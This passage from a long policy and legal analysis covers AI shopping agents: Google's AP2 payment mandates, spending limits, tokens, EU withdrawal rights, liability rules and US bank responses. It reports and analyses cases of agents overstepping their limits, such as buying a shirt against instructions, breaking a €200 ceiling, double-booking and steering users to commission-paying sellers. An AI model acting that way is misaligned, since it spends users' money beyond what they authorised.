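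The proposed Act could still help some users, because it keeps the existing ban on misleading practices. The Institute thinks a supplier would likely break the present law if it advertised its agent as independent while steering users to the traders that pay the highest commission. The same reasoning should apply to a supplier that advertises an off switch that doesn't work. But the ban targets false or misleading claims, and a supplier that openly offers an agent without an off switch may not be misleading anyone.

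The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the package, and they can amend it. The Act would be a regulation, so if they added the three controls to it, suppliers would face the same duty in all 27 member states without each country having to pass its own law.

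## The view that limits set in advance are enough

Under a third approach, a household sets limits once instead of approving a grocery order, or having the chance to object to one, every week. It might let the agent spend up to €150 a week at two named supermarkets until the end of the year without asking. The payment system blocks anything outside those limits, and the household cancels or returns purchases it regrets.

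### The case for deciding once

Someone who takes ten minutes to write a budget can think about what the family needs and can afford. Supporters of limits prefer one careful decision to a year of approving purchases without much thought.

An agent with a €400 limit can also book a €385 flight at once, even at 3 a.m., or buy concert tickets that sell out within minutes.

The household also knows in advance the most it can lose. A flight booked within the limit can't cost more than €400, whereas someone who approves purchases without reading them could agree to any price. The limit is less reassuring for repeated purchases, since €150 a week adds up to €7,800 a year.

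Perhaps the best argument for this view is that a bank or payment company, rather than the agent, can enforce the limit by refusing any payment above it. The limit should then hold even if the agent misreads its instructions or would ignore a budget that existed only in its own settings.

Google turned this idea into a technical standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Nicastro's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2* reports that more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, were working with Google on it at the launch. Mastercard also has its own system, Agent Pay. Information Age's *AI shopping arrives in Australia, retailers revolt* describes an early Australian purchase in which an agent bought cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. Mastercard described the purchase as "fully authorised with cardholder consent". This shows that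 the companies can make such a payment work, but one purchase is little evidence of how well limits protect people.

OpenAI, an agent supplier, expects users to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits. Rida, a legal writer, comes close to this view by making the agent's power to bind its user depend on a mandate that sellers can verify.

Even supporters do not always rely on limits alone. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes two of Google's launch examples in which the agent buys unattended. It buys a jacket when the price falls below a set level, and concert tickets when they are released. In the travel example, the traveller sets a budget and lets the agent arrange flights and hotels, but then approves both bookings. The German computer magazine *C't* is more cautious, according to The Star's *Agentic commerce* (2026). It advises people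 to set spending limits, confirm every purchase manually and never give an agent full access to a bank account.

### What a mandate records

A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the text. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* notes that AP2 produces a record of approval that a card company, bank or other payment service can check before it pays. AP2 does not move the money itself.

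Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. Early accounts describe an "intent mandate" for the user's limits and a "cart mandate" for the finished basket. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and uses different names. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in, where work on the core specification is to continue.

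The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate in version 0.2 of AP2. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the trader. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. The agent sends it to the credential provider, the business that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. The card network and the trader's payment processor may check it too.

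Each type can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits, because nobody yet knows exactly what the agent will buy. A closed mandate describes one finished purchase, with the actual items in the checkout mandate and the amount in the payment mandate. A digital fingerprint of the order links the two closed mandates, so nobody can attach approval for one basket to payment for another.

An open checkout mandate can restrict the purchase to certain traders and to a list of acceptable products, each with a quantity. An open payment mandate offers more choices:

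- a minimum and maximum for each payment
- a total budget for repeated payments
- how often the agent may pay, and how many times in all
- which traders it may pay
- which card, account or payment service it may use
- the dates between which the payment may take place.

For the weekly groceries, the household could combine a €150 maximum with weekly payments and an annual budget of €6,000. The budget would save the household up to €1,800 a year compared with the weekly maximum alone. It would not stop the agent from adding €20 of unwanted food to each order, as long as spending stayed within the limits.

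The product list works for a pair of shoes in either of two colours, but it suits groceries less well because a household would have to identify every acceptable brand of milk, bread and cheese in advance. The household could leave the list out, but then the mandate would not restrict what the agent buys from the supermarket.

### Buying with and without the user present

The two kinds of purchase differ mainly in who signs the closed mandates. If the user is present, the agent assembles the basket, and the trader signs the order to confirm its contents. The agent then passes the details to a screen that shows the user the purchase and the payment method, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. The user approves with a fingerprint or similar check, which signs the closed checkout and payment mandates.

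The credential provider checks the payment mandate and creates a payment token. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the trader, who compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment. The payment processor makes its own check, and then the agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment. For the user, this is the confirmation model with a more detailed record.

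If the user doesn't want to be present for the purchase, they approve limits in advance. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user then approves the limits on the trusted surface, which signs the open mandates. When the agent later finds a purchase that it believes fits, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and submits them with the open ones. The credential provider must check the payment against the payment limits, and the trader must check the basket against the checkout limits. If either check fails, the purchase should fail.

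AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a possible attacker. It therefore requires ordinary, predictable software to make these checks, even where a trader or wallet uses a language model for other tasks. The trusted surface cannot use a language model at all. A persuasive message on a fake website might fool the agent, but it should not change the result when the wallet compares a €450 price with a €400 limit.

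In one arrangement that AP2 allows, the company that provides the agent, rather than the user, signs with its own key to vouch for the user's approval. If the agent made a mistake and the user disputed the purchase, the user would then depend partly on that company's records.

A trader can also ask the user to confirm a purchase. An airline might do this if it is unsure whether a ticket meets the user's needs, for instance because the request does not name a particular product. The purchase then becomes one with the user present. This could catch some mistakes, but an airline that wants to sell the seat has little reason to interrupt a purchase that already satisfies every limit.

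### Tokens that work only for one purchase

The payment tokens that replace card numbers, as in ChatGPT Wallet, can also be limited, for example to one trader, a maximum amount or a certain period. A thief who steals a token for a €185 payment to one airline cannot use it to buy a television.

The mandate records the permission, and the token is used to make the payment. In AP2, the credential provider checks the payment mandate and may share it with the card network to obtain a suitably limited token. The payment processor must then check that the token belongs to this order. One way to do that is to put the closed payment mandate inside the token.

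Payment companies also offer limited tokens outside AP2. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens work with one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. Visa and Mastercard issue tokens that identify an agent the cardholder has authorised.

Expiry matters because an agent can keep spending under a permission that the household has forgotten. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task, and its documentation gives the example of a mandate for a pair of gold trainers that expires after one hour. A mandate to wait for a cheap fare may need to last several weeks, and one for groceries might have to last all year. Some systems allow a token to be cancelled early, but that is part of the question of whether switching off the agent ends its purchases.

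A token restricts a purchase only in the ways the household's permission specifies. If the household has not listed permitted traders, a fake shop can offer a television at a plausible price and receive a valid token for that amount. The fraudster running the shop can't use the token anywhere else, but already has the household's money.

### The flight under a €200 ceiling

Suppose the household needs only a one-way ticket this time and lowers its spending limit from €400 to €200. It tells the agent to book a flight for the first weekend in May with either of two airlines, signs open mandates that expire in a week, and then stops monitoring the agent. The payment mandate contains the €200 limit and the names of both airlines.

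| What the agent tries to buy | Does the system block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A €230 ticket | Yes | The price is above the maximum |
| A €185 ticket from an unknown website | Yes | The seller is not on the list |
| A €185 ticket after the mandate has expired | Yes | The permission has ended |
| A €185 ticket for the second weekend in May | No | The mandate has no limit for travel dates |
| A €185 ticket that leaves at 5 a.m. without luggage | No | The mandate has no limit for quality |
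| A €185 ticket when the other airline charges €120 | No | The agent may spend any amount up to the maximum |

AP2's limits don't block a booking for the wrong weekend because the date limit applies to the payment, not to the journey. The household could prevent this by listing the identifiers of flights on the right weekend, if the airline gives each flight its own. But somebody would first have to find those flights, which is much of the work the household wanted the agent to do. If the agent made the list, the household would need to check it.

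AP2 also lets developers add new kinds of limit, provided they define exactly how software should check them. Airlines could agree on one for travel dates, and perhaps another for luggage. Judgements of quality are harder to turn into rules. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The standard limits can enforce the price, but not closeness to the stage unless someone has listed the acceptable tickets in advance.

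This gap is serious because agents in Visa's shopping test often chose badly. A television that doesn't suit gaming may still cost what the shopper planned to spend.

The agent could also buy twice. Two €185 tickets, one from each airline, would each be within the ceiling but cost €370 together. AP2 forbids the agent to use its permission again unless it has received a rejection for the first attempt, but a faulty agent may not follow that rule. A wallet that tracks used mandates could be a stronger safeguard.

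A price limit could even raise the price if the airline knew about it. According to The Star, *c't* warns that retailers could build customer profiles from the data that agents need and charge some customers more. AP2 makes the airline less likely to see the limit by putting it in the payment mandate, which is meant for the payment companies and not for the trader. But one business may play several roles, and an airline that processes its own payments could learn that the household was willing to pay €200.

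This protection works only if the agent has no other way to pay. If the household has given it the password to an airline account with a saved card, the agent may be able to book the €230 ticket there without presenting a mandate. A household that wants its limit to hold should remove saved cards from the accounts its agent can use, or require separate approval for payments from them.

### Proof without compensation

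Aashis Luitel, who has studied records of data breaches, describes a simpler failure in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's supplier can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

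Luitel traces the problem to standing permissions. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier. The shop still sees a valid login, but the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's supplier. Luitel wants the agent to carry permission for each task, with clear limits, a check before each action and records that show any later changes.

AP2 meets part of this demand. Without a payment mandate for the shirt, the wallet should not release a token, and the purchase should fail. If the agent has a mandate, the fingerprints connect the user's limits to the basket and the payment, so investigators can see whether the agent bought from the wrong trader or the wallet let through an excessive price.

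The record alone does not return any money. AP2 explains how to check mandates and receipts as evidence but does not cover how disputes are handled. The household could have complete proof that the wallet failed to enforce the €200 ceiling and still have to argue with the wallet provider, the bank and the supplier over a refund.

Supporters can reasonably reply that blocking a payment is better than compensating for it later, because a limit that works leaves nothing to refund. They can also argue that evidence makes compensation rules easier to apply, since a bank needs to know which company failed before it can sensibly charge it. AP2's stated aim is to help payment networks establish such rules, not to write them. Which company should pay when someone breaches a mandate is a question for liability law.

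Those replies work well for the €230 ticket but not for the purchase for the wrong weekend. That purchase satisfies every limit, so the records would show a valid permission and a correct payment. Those records could count against the household, just as the record of an approval could.

A better record would include the household's original words. Luitel proposes that the supplier keep the user's request and turn it into precise limits, which the user then sees and approves. If the request mentioned the first weekend in May and the limits did not, comparing them would show that the mistake began when the request was turned into limits. AP2 does not specify how the agent should work out the user's task, so its mandates may not include the original words needed to settle the dispute.

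On 21 July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would address some of this. It would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct NIST, the national standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a single chain of evidence connecting the supplier, the shop and the payment service.

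### Undoing a purchase afterwards

When a limit does not prevent a mistaken purchase, people who use agents in the EU may be able to cancel it under the 14-day right of withdrawal. The period normally starts when goods arrive or, for services, when the parties conclude the contract. Buyers do not need to give a reason, so they do not have to prove that the agent made a mistake, and the trader does not have to judge whether the purchase suits them.

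This suits unattended buying. If the agent orders the wrong television, the household will notice when the box arrives and then has two weeks to withdraw. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the household may have to pay to send the television back, so an agent that makes many bad choices can still be expensive.

The online withdrawal function has also made withdrawing simpler. It comes from a 2023 directive (Osborne Clarke, *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked*, 2025). Traders have had to provide it since 19 June 2026, and they must label it clearly and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the trader must send an acknowledgement with the date and time. A household with several online orders no longer has to search for an email address or write a letter for each one.

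Unfortunately, the flight and fresh food are not the only purchases outside the right of withdrawal. Two other exceptions also affect things that a household might want an agent to buy quickly:

- The right does not apply to hotel rooms, hire cars, catering or leisure activities when the contract sets a specific date or period. Cinema tickets like those in Mastercard's Australian demonstration would normally fall under this exception in the EU.
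- Consumers can lose the right for digital content, such as a film download, once the trader starts to supply it. For paid content, they must first have agreed to the immediate start and acknowledged that they will lose the right.

These exceptions are reasonable because a hotel may be unable to resell a room cancelled on the day of arrival, and a shop can't resell returned fish. But the same difficulty makes an agent's mistake harder to repair. For the one-way ticket, the household's €200 ceiling is therefore also a fair estimate of what a wrong booking could cost, unless the airline's terms allow a refund.

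The exception for digital content creates a further problem when an agent does the buying. A person buying a film sees a box about starting immediately and losing the right to withdraw, and can decide whether to tick it. An agent may tick it because the purchase requires it. If the law attributes that choice to the household, the household loses its right to withdraw even though the agent stayed within its spending limit. None of AP2's standard limits requires an agent to refuse such terms.

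Other consumer rights fill only some of the gaps. In the UK, the competition regulator has confirmed that the rules on giving customers accurate information also apply to AI agents that retailers use, according to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*. A shopper may have a claim if a shop's agent gives the wrong price or misdescribes a product. Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act can make a credit card company responsible when a trader misrepresents or fails to deliver goods costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Neither rule helps if the airline described the flight correctly and the household's own agent picked the wrong weekend.

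In the streaming trial, the 14-day withdrawal period usually starts when the agent signs up, not when the first payment leaves the account. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a consumer normally has only one right to withdraw from a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. The consumer gets a second right when payments begin only if the trader failed to make clear at the start that the service would later cost money. With a 30-day trial, the first withdrawal period ends more than two weeks before the first charge. A household that learns of the subscription from its bank statement is then normally too late to withdraw and has to cancel under the subscription's ordinary terms.

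## The view that suppliers should answer for unwanted purchases, and the law on who pays

Approvals, objections and spending limits require the household to read a screen, answer an alert or write good instructions, although people use agents largely to avoid such work. Some lawyers would instead make the supplier pay for purchases the user did not want.

### The case for making suppliers pay

A supplier can see errors that no single household would notice. Suppose an agent exceeds its user's price limit once in every 1,000 flight bookings. A household that books three flights a year would experience this error about once in 333 years. A supplier with a million such households would see 3,000 cases a year, or about eight a day, and could fix the error for everyone with one update.

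The supplier can also insure against these errors or spread their cost. If each of the 3,000 mistakes costs €350, the total is €1.05 million, or €1.05 per household per year. Many people would pay slightly more for an agent if they didn't have to worry about losing €350. When the European Law Institute presented its Model Rules in June 2025, the discussion covered insurance and the idea that suppliers are the "best risk avoiders", the businesses best placed to prevent the loss.

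Liability would also affect what suppliers build. A supplier that earns a commission on every sale and pays nothing for unwanted ones has little reason to add a check that stops purchases. If it had to refund €350 each time its agent ignored a ceiling, it would have good reason to enforce the ceiling with ordinary software that the language model can't override.

User controls are a weak substitute for supplier liability because the supplier builds the controls too. A household can set a spending limit carefully and still have an agent that ignores it. If the law then holds the household at fault for missing an alert, it makes the household responsible for catching a fault in the supplier's product.

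### Duties of loyalty

An agent can also work as its supplier intends and still serve someone other than the user. With a €400 ceiling, it might pass over a €340 fare and buy an equally good one for €385 from an airline that pays commission. The ceiling would not stop that purchase. Banks say their customers are unsure whether AI agents are on their side, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

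The law already deals with this problem when the agent is a person. A broker or buying agent generally owes the client a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the client's benefit and not taking secret commissions. The American privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a similar duty on companies that people trust with their data. Under such a duty, the supplier of a shopping agent would have to make it pick the €340 fare unless the household had a reason to prefer the other one. Article 12 of the Model Rules only requires suppliers to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

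Loyalty is harder to check than compliance with a price ceiling. A more expensive flight may leave at a better time, and a supplier could nearly always find a reason like this for the choice. A duty of loyalty also does little about malfunctions. An agent that misreads €200 as €2,000 is not favouring anyone, so a household would need a separate rule on errors to get its money back.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority enforces the consumer law that applies to retailers' AI agents. Since 2025 it has been able to fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and order them to compensate customers, without first going to court. It could use these powers against a supplier that advertised a firm spending limit and sold an agent that regularly broke it. A household whose agent bought one unwanted ticket would probably still have to pursue its own claim.

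### Traders, careless users and the cost to suppliers

The law could release the household from the ticket, but this would leave the airline with an empty seat that it sold in good faith. The law could instead keep the ticket binding and make the agent's supplier reimburse the household. This is fairer to the airline, which did not choose the agent and can't inspect it, though the household has to pay first.

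Suppliers might object that users would become careless. Someone who expects a refund has less reason to set a sensible spending limit or look at alerts, and a few people would blame the agent after changing their holiday plans. The risk is smaller if suppliers pay only when the agent breaks a recorded instruction, such as one in a signed mandate. A €350 ticket clearly breaks a €200 limit, but it is hard to judge whether a disappointing hotel breaks an instruction to book a "nice" one.

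If the agent breaks the ceiling once in 20 bookings instead of once in 1,000, the average cost for the same three flights rises from €1.05 to €52.50 per household per year. An error rate of around one in 20 is plausible, since 43% of trips in Visa's shopping test failed to produce a suitable purchase or suggestion. A large company could cover the cost, but a start-up with no record of past losses might not find an insurer.

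This concern underlies Sophia Tang's criticism that some liability provisions in the Model Rules burden suppliers too heavily and could discourage innovation. Her criticism has some merit for small suppliers. But if an agent's mistakes cost €52.50 a year, someone has to bear that cost whether or not the supplier is liable. If the supplier pays, the agent's price will reflect the cost, and people can compare it with the time they save.

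### A €350 flight under a €200 ceiling

A single example makes the existing rules easier to compare. A household tells its agent to spend no more than €200 on a flight. This limit is set only in the agent's app, so no bank or wallet enforces it. The agent finds a non-refundable ticket for €350 and sends an alert, which nobody sees. When the time to object runs out, the agent accepts the airline's terms and pays.

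The household may have claims against the airline, its bank and the agent's supplier, each governed by different law. It has lost the full €350 if the flight is useless to it, but only €150 if it can use the ticket and would otherwise have found one for €200.

### Whether the household owes the airline: the UN and European rules

Under Article 7 of the UN commission's model law on automated contracting, the airline and the household can agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whose act a purchase is. Without an agreement, the purchase is attributed to the person who uses the system to make it. The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters and who benefited.

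In the flight case, these factors suggest that the household is the user, because it chose the agent, set the ceiling and receives the ticket. A company does not become the user merely because it runs the agent as a service. The household also cannot avoid having the purchase attributed to it just because the result was unexpected.

However, Article 7 only identifies the person behind the purchase. It leaves to other law who finally bears the loss, including any claim the household has against the supplier. UNCITRAL explains that it wrote its older texts assuming that the parties, or someone acting for them, ran their own systems, whereas people now often use systems they can barely control.

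Article 8 offers some relief from unexpected purchases, but it is optional, so a country can adopt the model law without it. It prevents the airline from relying on the purchase if two things are true:

- The household could not reasonably have expected its agent to act as it did.
- The airline knew, or should have known, that the household did not expect it.

The household has a good argument that it could not reasonably have expected the purchase. The ticket cost 75% more than the ceiling, and the drafters had in mind results that a person would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. The missed alert weakens the argument, because the airline could reply that a household whose phone displayed the price before the purchase should have expected it. The household could answer that nobody expects an agent to ignore its ceiling, with or without an alert. Article 8 requires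 an objective judgement in the light of all the circumstances, and a court could decide the point either way.

The bigger obstacle is that the airline could not see the ceiling in the agent's app, so the household would normally bear the loss under Article 8. The household would be in a better position if the agent had sent the €200 ceiling with the booking, but it might then pay more when fares are cheap.

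Article 8 also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. An airline could write into its terms that customers accept whatever their agents buy, although consumer law on unfair terms might stop it from enforcing that clause.

Article 22 of the European Law Institute's Model Rules may be more generous. It limits attribution when an agent departs from reasonable expectations, and the Institute describes it as a safeguard against malfunction or overreach. Paying €350 when the ceiling was €200 looks like overreach. If only the household's expectations matter, the ticket does not bind the household and the airline must return the money. If the airline must also have had reason to suspect a problem, the result is the same as under Article 8.

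Tang's worry about fairness to traders applies to the generous reading. The Model Rules also contain a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties. Together, the two provisions could free the household and let an airline recover its loss from the supplier. But the Model Rules are only a proposal, so the household can't rely on them in court.

Tang also questioned the theory behind the rules, which treat the AI agent as a tool. The owner of a tool that goes wrong usually bears the consequences, but a human agent who exceeds their authority may not bind the client at all. Article 22 keeps the language of tools but gives the user something close to the client's protection. Judges used to the law of agency might find this familiar, but whether the AI is called a tool or an agent matters less than what the airline could have known.

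Until countries adopt such rules, European courts have to rely on their national law of mistake, which was not written for this situation. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, who helped to draft the Model Rules, notes that ideas such as consent, error and fault are hard to apply under a strictly human-centred contract law when software acts alone. In *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2025), she still argues for recognising contracts made this way.

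In the flight case, it is unclear who made the mistake. The household knew what it wanted and said so, and the agent has no beliefs in the legal sense that could be mistaken. The drafters of the UN model law considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind when software acts for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone used it. The drafters dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

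### Whether the household owes the airline: US law

In the United States, the main law on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Its term "electronic agent" means any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so it covers an airline's booking system as well as a household's AI agent.

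Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the terms, so the household can't get out of the ticket purchase by arguing that no human agreed to it. New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's act is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

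Section 10 allows an individual to undo some errors, but it may not solve the household's problem because it covers errors made while dealing with the electronic agent of *another person*, and only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The standard example is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page. The shopper must promptly report the error, must return the goods or follow the shop's reasonable instructions, and must not have benefited from the goods.

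The household's case fits this poorly. The error was made by a software agent rather than an individual, and that agent was working for the household. The relevant electronic agent on the other side is the airline's booking system, which probably displayed the price and asked for confirmation, giving the household's agent an opportunity to stop.

A lawyer might argue that the AI agent belongs to its supplier, so the household was dealing with "another person's" electronic agent when it gave its instructions. This would fit a case in which the user typed €2,000 instead of €200 and the app never repeated the figure back. But section 10 was written to undo a transaction between the individual and the business whose system they used. Using it to cancel a contract with an airline that had nothing to do with the app would stretch it well beyond that purpose. The argument fails here anyway, because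 the user typed the right number.

When section 10 does not apply, UETA leaves the error to other law. A US court can sometimes release a person from a contract for their own mistake, for instance if the other side had reason to know of it. Courts make a similar inquiry under agency law's rule on apparent authority. Under either rule, the household is likely to lose against an airline that knew nothing of the error.

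It might do better to challenge the non-refundable term instead of the price. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026), written for the US law firm FBT Gibbons, gives an almost identical example, in which an agent books a non-refundable fare on terms the user never reviewed. Courts usually uphold standard online terms because the customer had a chance to read them before clicking. That reasoning is weaker when the customer never visited the checkout page.

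Patel still expects courts to be reluctant to throw out standard terms, since terms don't become more one-sided when software accepts them. He thinks more of the loss will fall on whichever party is least able to reconstruct what the terms were and how they became part of the deal. An airline that kept a dated copy of its terms would then be in a stronger position than one that could only point to its current website.

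### Whether the bank has to refund the payment

The household could also tell its bank that it never authorised the €350 payment. The rules depend on where the household lives and how the agent paid.

| | US credit cards | US debit cards and bank transfers | EU card payments and transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Truth in Lending Act | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | Second Payment Services Directive |
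| When a payment is unauthorised | The person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder did not benefit | Someone other than the customer made it without actual authority, and the customer did not benefit | The customer did not consent to it in the form agreed with the bank |
| Usual limit on the customer's loss | $50 | $50 or $500 depending on how quickly the customer reports a lost card or code, and possibly more after 60 days | €50, or the full loss after fraud or gross negligence |

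For US debit cards and transfers, who pays depends on whether the household gave the agent access. Regulation E does not treat payments as unauthorized if they are made by a person to whom the customer gave a card, password or similar means of access, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The official commentary applies this even if a relative or colleague spends more than the customer allowed. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, says that sharing a password therefore shifts liability to the customer.

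If the rule treats an AI agent like that relative, the household bears the loss. In the regulation, "person" covers people and organisations but not AI agents, though this may not protect the household. The bank could treat the supplier as the person to whom the household gave access, or treat the agent as a tool the household used to make the payment itself. Neither reading is settled yet.

US credit card law leads to much the same result on different grounds. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 liability limit did not protect the cardholder, because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A user who gives an agent a saved card and a €200 ceiling is in a similar position. A court today might distinguish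 a single-use payment token from a plastic card that someone can use anywhere, but that argument would be difficult to make if the token had no price limit of its own.

In the EU, the agent would often have trouble making the payment. Banks must generally apply strong customer authentication to online payments, such as a fingerprint together with the user's phone, and link it to the exact amount and payee. The €350 payment would stall because everyone is asleep. An unattended agent needs either an exception, such as a payment that the trader initiates under an earlier agreement, or access to the household's security codes.

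If the payment goes through, the household can argue that it consented to no more than €200. The bank can answer that it received consent in the agreed form and did not know about the limit. The directive lets customers agree spending limits with their bank, and a payment above such a limit would be much easier to challenge. The directive does not specifically address a limit that the customer gave only to an AI agent, so it remains unclear whether that limit restricts the customer's consent.

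Handing over security codes makes the claim harder. EU customers must take reasonable steps to keep their codes safe, and a bank could treat sharing them with an agent as gross negligence. The household would then bear the full loss even if the payment was unauthorised. Missing the alert does not count as consent to the payment, but a household that discovers the booking must report it to the bank without undue delay.

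Another European rule covers payments that the trader initiates. A customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. The household would say that it approved only a range, up to €200, while the airline's bank would say that the agent approved exactly €350. They would again be disputing whether the agent's approval counts as the household's.

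The payment and the purchase are separate, so even after the bank refunds the household, the airline can ask for its €350 again if the ticket is still binding.

### Whether the supplier has to pay

The user's most natural claim is against the supplier, because its agent did not follow an instruction it had accepted. In the EU, the rules on digital services apply to paid agents and to many free ones whose users provide personal data instead of money. An agent that lets its user set a limit and then exceeds it almost certainly does not conform to the contract. For a service that runs continuously, the supplier generally has to prove that the agent worked properly.

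The usual remedies help less. Repairing the agent does not return the €350, and a price reduction is worth nothing if the agent was free. Compensation for the ticket depends on each country's law of damages. The supplier might argue that the household should have answered the alert, and a court could reduce the award for that reason.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss such as the cost of an unwanted ticket.

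US users depend heavily on the supplier's terms, which may cap or exclude its liability. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. This is the clearest official support in the United States for making suppliers pay, but it is one attorney's position and not a rule.

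### What banks said in autumn 2026

The largest US banks first responded to the uncertainty by blocking or limiting outside agents. In October, Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customer accounts or make transactions, though some services could still read account data with the customer's permission. Bank of America limited agents' access while it worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and said a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready, and warned of thousands of "rogue agents".

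These statements come from Albu (2026), *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. The article also points to a motive besides safety, since agents could move idle money into accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Better liability rules alone might therefore not persuade banks to let agents in, even if their worry about liability is real.

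In November, banks addressed responsibility for agents' actions in their contracts. Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, on the South Korean news site Wikitree. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several of these banks were building their own AI assistants at the same time.

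Wells Fargo's version took effect on 24 November for roughly 70 million digital customers. Transactions by an agent are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, is softer, saying that requests through an AI tool "may be treated" as the customer's own. It adds that customers are responsible for managing the tool's access and that the bank may block some tools.

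For the €350 flight, such a clause may change little, because Regulation E already leaves the loss with customers who gave an agent their password. The clause matters more if a thief breaks into the agent and empties the account. The customer never gave the thief access, so the payments may well be unauthorised under federal law, and customers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A bank that refused a refund because of its new terms could therefore lose in court. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers who advise banks expect litigation over the limits of consumer protection law.

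Banks also have a reasonable complaint, which speakers at The Clearing House's conference discussed. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, so it can't tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. This is a reason to give banks access to the user's limits, but a poor reason to charge the customer in every case, since the customer can't inspect the agent's software either.

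Regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, according to Albu, but the new contract terms have been less welcome. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that by 8 December the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts. If California forces banks to drop the terms, the banks may pay more claims or block more agents. Neither would make the agent's supplier contribute to the €350.

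## Whether people notice alerts and act in time

The household whose agent exceeded a €200 ceiling could have avoided the dispute by answering one alert. How well alerts protect people depends on how often people notice them in time and how well they judge the information shown.

### How an alert works

The agent finds an offer and stops just before accepting it, which in the original example of a €385 flight with a €400 ceiling means at the airline's payment page. It sends the household a message with the item, the total price, the main terms and the deadline for answering. If the household answers in time, the agent does what it says. If nobody does, the agent drops the purchase under the confirmation model and completes it under the objection model.

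Since the fare can change during the wait, the agent should check the offer again before accepting. If the fare has risen from €385 to €398, the agent should send a new alert, even though €398 is still below the €400 ceiling, because the household's silence applied only to the €385 fare.

The agent also can't tell whether a silent user read the message and was happy with it, or had no signal. Under the objection model, it buys the ticket in both cases. A delivery receipt from the phone would let the agent wait when the message has not arrived, but the receipt can't prove that anyone read the message.

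The wording of an alert matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents that handle computer files. Problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a technical command instead of its effect on the files. A shopping agent would make the same mistake if it sent the household a fare code instead of saying that the flight leaves at 5 a.m. on Saturday, includes no luggage and can't be refunded.

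### How long the user gets

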